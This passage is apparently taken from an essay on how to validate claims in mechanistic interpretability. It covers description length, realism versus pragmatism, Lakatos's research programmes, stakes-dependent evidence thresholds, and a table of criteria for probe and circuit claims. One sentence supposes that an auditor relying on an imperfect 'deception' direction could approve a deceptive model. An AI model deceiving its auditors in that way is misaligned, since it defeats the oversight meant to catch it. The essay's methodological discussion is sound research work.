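Suppose that adding "except in toaster reviews" to the explanation "the score follows the customer's verdict" improves the first term by 5 bits but adds 12 bits of complexity. The total falls by 7 bits, so the explanation is better without the exception. When everything is measured in bits, this is the minimum description length principle again, restricted to nearby alternatives. Because of that restriction, a false explanation such as "the score follows cheerful wording" could also be hard to vary, since no small edit turns it into a statement about the verdict. This is a good reason to use the criterion for choosing between explanations and not for admitting them.

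### Is there one true description?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs alone isn't enough.

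Realism makes some criteria more important. If there is only one right description, then two methods that disagree can't both have found it, and an explanation with parts that do nothing is partly wrong. But Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches in a tiny XOR network, which is hard to reconcile with there being only one right description. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues raises a similar problem. A researcher has to translate an explanation into activations before comparing the two, and the theorem shows that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit.

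Pragmatists ask for less. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts the views of Neel Nanda, a co-author of the linear Othello study, and Leo Gao. Nanda would ground the work in real models and judge progress by empirical feedback, even if understanding stays partial. Gao defends a long-term bet on finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to hold when the model changes. The essay attributes their disagreement to the lack of an agreed goal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the two approaches as separate research orientations, each with its own aims and trade-offs.

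The most extreme position is operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept is only the operations used to measure it. On this view, "sentiment direction" would mean whatever a given probe returns. Two probes that disagreed would define two concepts, so a test of convergence could never fail. Mechanistic Validity rejects operationalism for what it calls moderate realism, the view that circuits are real but the instruments for finding them are fallible.

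The dispute between pragmatists and realists affects few of the criteria. Both have to check that a direction said to represent complaints doesn't track politeness instead, because a politeness direction would stop predicting complaints once the retailer's customers became ruder. Both also need comparisons with chance. They disagree when two descriptions make the same predictions in every case anyone cares about. The pragmatist accepts either description, while the realist wants the case reported as undecided. A researcher loses nothing by reporting it as undecided, so a paper doesn't need to resolve the dispute.

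### Protecting new ideas

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right to ignore some refutations. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described research programmes as having a hard core, which their supporters agree to keep, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it. A century later, chlorine turned out to be a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

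Linear probes for black and white discs did badly on the Othello network, so a reviewer who insisted on a linear representation would have rejected the claim that the network represents the board. Linear probes worked once the discs were relabelled as "mine" and "yours". The relabelling might have been an excuse, but it also led to a new prediction, that adding a single direction would flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, and the prediction came true. Lakatos called a research programme progressive when its adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating when they only explain failures away, as when someone calls a representation "distributed" and tests nothing further.

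Mechanistic Validity borrows these terms and calls a circuit degenerating if researchers found it by swapping activations and have only tested it the same way. This stretches the idea. Lakatos was judging a series of theories over time, so a first study can't be degenerating on its own.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme, because it may recover. A scientist can work without a deadline, but an auditor has to decide whether to approve a model by a particular day. An auditor who relies on a "deception" direction that still has unexplained anomalies may approve a deceptive model. Lan and colleagues think that free exploration was good for the field when it began, and that the field now has enough experience to start setting standards. Researchers' need for time and auditors' need for a decision conflict less if researchers can pursue a claim labelled "proposed"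 for as long as they like, and auditors don't use it as evidence until it has passed a test that it could have failed.

### How much evidence is enough

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's account of validity to the evaluation of machine learning models. That account implies that the evidence a claim needs depends on how the claim is used, because a new use brings new inferences to check. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the required strength of evidence depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

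Suppose that relying on a true claim gains G and relying on a false one loses L. If p is the probability that the claim is true, relying on it pays when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (L + G).

If the retailer uses the sentiment score to choose cheerful quotations for a newsletter, L and G might be equal, and p has to exceed 0.5. If the score decides whether anyone reads a report of an electric shock, L might be 19 times G, and p has to exceed 0.95. The earlier example of independent tests assumed that 30 per cent of claims are true and that each test passes 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. On those figures, a claim that passes one test has a 0.66 probability of being true, which rises to 0.90 after two passes and about 0.975 after three. One test is therefore enough for choosing quotations, but screening reports of electric shocks requires three.

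The best argument for requiring the same amount of evidence for every claim is that people reuse claims for purposes they weren't tested for. A direction that someone validated for a newsletter can end up in an alarm system two years later, when nobody remembers how lightly it was tested. People who have a product to ship may also persuade themselves that the stakes are low. Both are reasons to standardize what a paper must report, so that later users can judge the evidence for themselves, but they don't show that every user should demand the same amount of it.

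Higher stakes don't make every criterion relevant. The alarm works directly from the score, so requiring evidence that the network uses the representation would delay the alarm's deployment without making customers safer.

### Testing the criteria

Mandatory criteria can reject true claims or let false ones through, and long lists are prone to the first error. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are true, and each claim must pass a series of independent tests with the error rates above. About 197 true claims and one false one would pass four tests. About 129 true claims and almost no false ones would pass eight, so the last four tests would reject about 68 true claims to catch one false one. Real tests share weaknesses, so false claims would get through more often than this, but adding tests with the same weaknesses wouldn't help much.

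Little is known about the real error rates. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six circuits from the research literature preserve the model's behaviour, are localized and are minimal. Circuits built by hand fully met these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Some of the discovered circuits may have been partly wrong, or the criteria may suit only networks that are tidier than learned ones, and we can't tell which from the hand-built circuits.

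The replication by Bayat Makou and colleagues is a clearer reason for caution about requiring convergence. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject, they again found circuits that differed in structure but worked across conditions. Requiring circuits to overlap could reject any of them, even though each performs the task.

If a probe does no better on a trained network than on random ones, its accuracy isn't evidence for the claim, even if the claim is true. This comparison can therefore be mandatory without excluding good evidence. But a claim that fails a minimality test may still have excellent evidence behind it, because the network may contain redundant copies of the representation. Making that test mandatory could therefore exclude good evidence. The table applies this reasoning to each criterion.

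| Criterion | How a true claim could fail | How a false claim could pass | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Only by being badly worded | Easily, since precise claims can be false | Always |
| Condition of refutation | The metric or threshold is a poor choice | The threshold is too lenient | Before anyone relies on the claim, but not during exploration |
| Better than chance | The sample is small or the method is weak | A rival concept also beats chance | Always |
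| Rival concepts excluded | The edits change the target by accident | Nobody tests the right rival | For any claim that the score tracks a particular concept, with untested rivals named |
| Evidence of use | The intervention is too weak, or backups take over | The intervention wakes a dormant pathway | For claims that the network uses or represents the concept |
| Minimality | The network keeps several copies | A small vehicle has the wrong label | No, but authors should report known copies and idle parts |
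| Structural plausibility | The structure is unfamiliar | Weights that suit the role suit other roles too | Only where the architecture makes the claim impossible |
| Independent methods | Different parts do the same work | The methods share labels or assumptions | When a mistake would be costly |

The refutation condition is the hardest criterion to classify as mandatory or optional. Mechanistic Validity makes it the first gate, which under a strict reading would exclude the Othello claim because nobody set a pass mark for it. That seems wrong, since the rules of the game left the researchers almost no room to adjust their predictions afterwards. But most concepts have no such rules. For sentiment or deception, a researcher can nearly always find some measure on which the direction looks good, and writing the condition in advance is the easiest protection against that. An author who didn't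 write one can still do so now and run one more test on new data.

Mechanistic Validity's five construct criteria don't cover whether an internal state can be wrong about its input, probably because the paper was written with circuits in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do include this requirement, by adopting Harding's three criteria in their account of representation. The retailer doesn't need it, but an engineer who says that the model misread a furious customer needs evidence of misrepresentation, even if the stakes are low.
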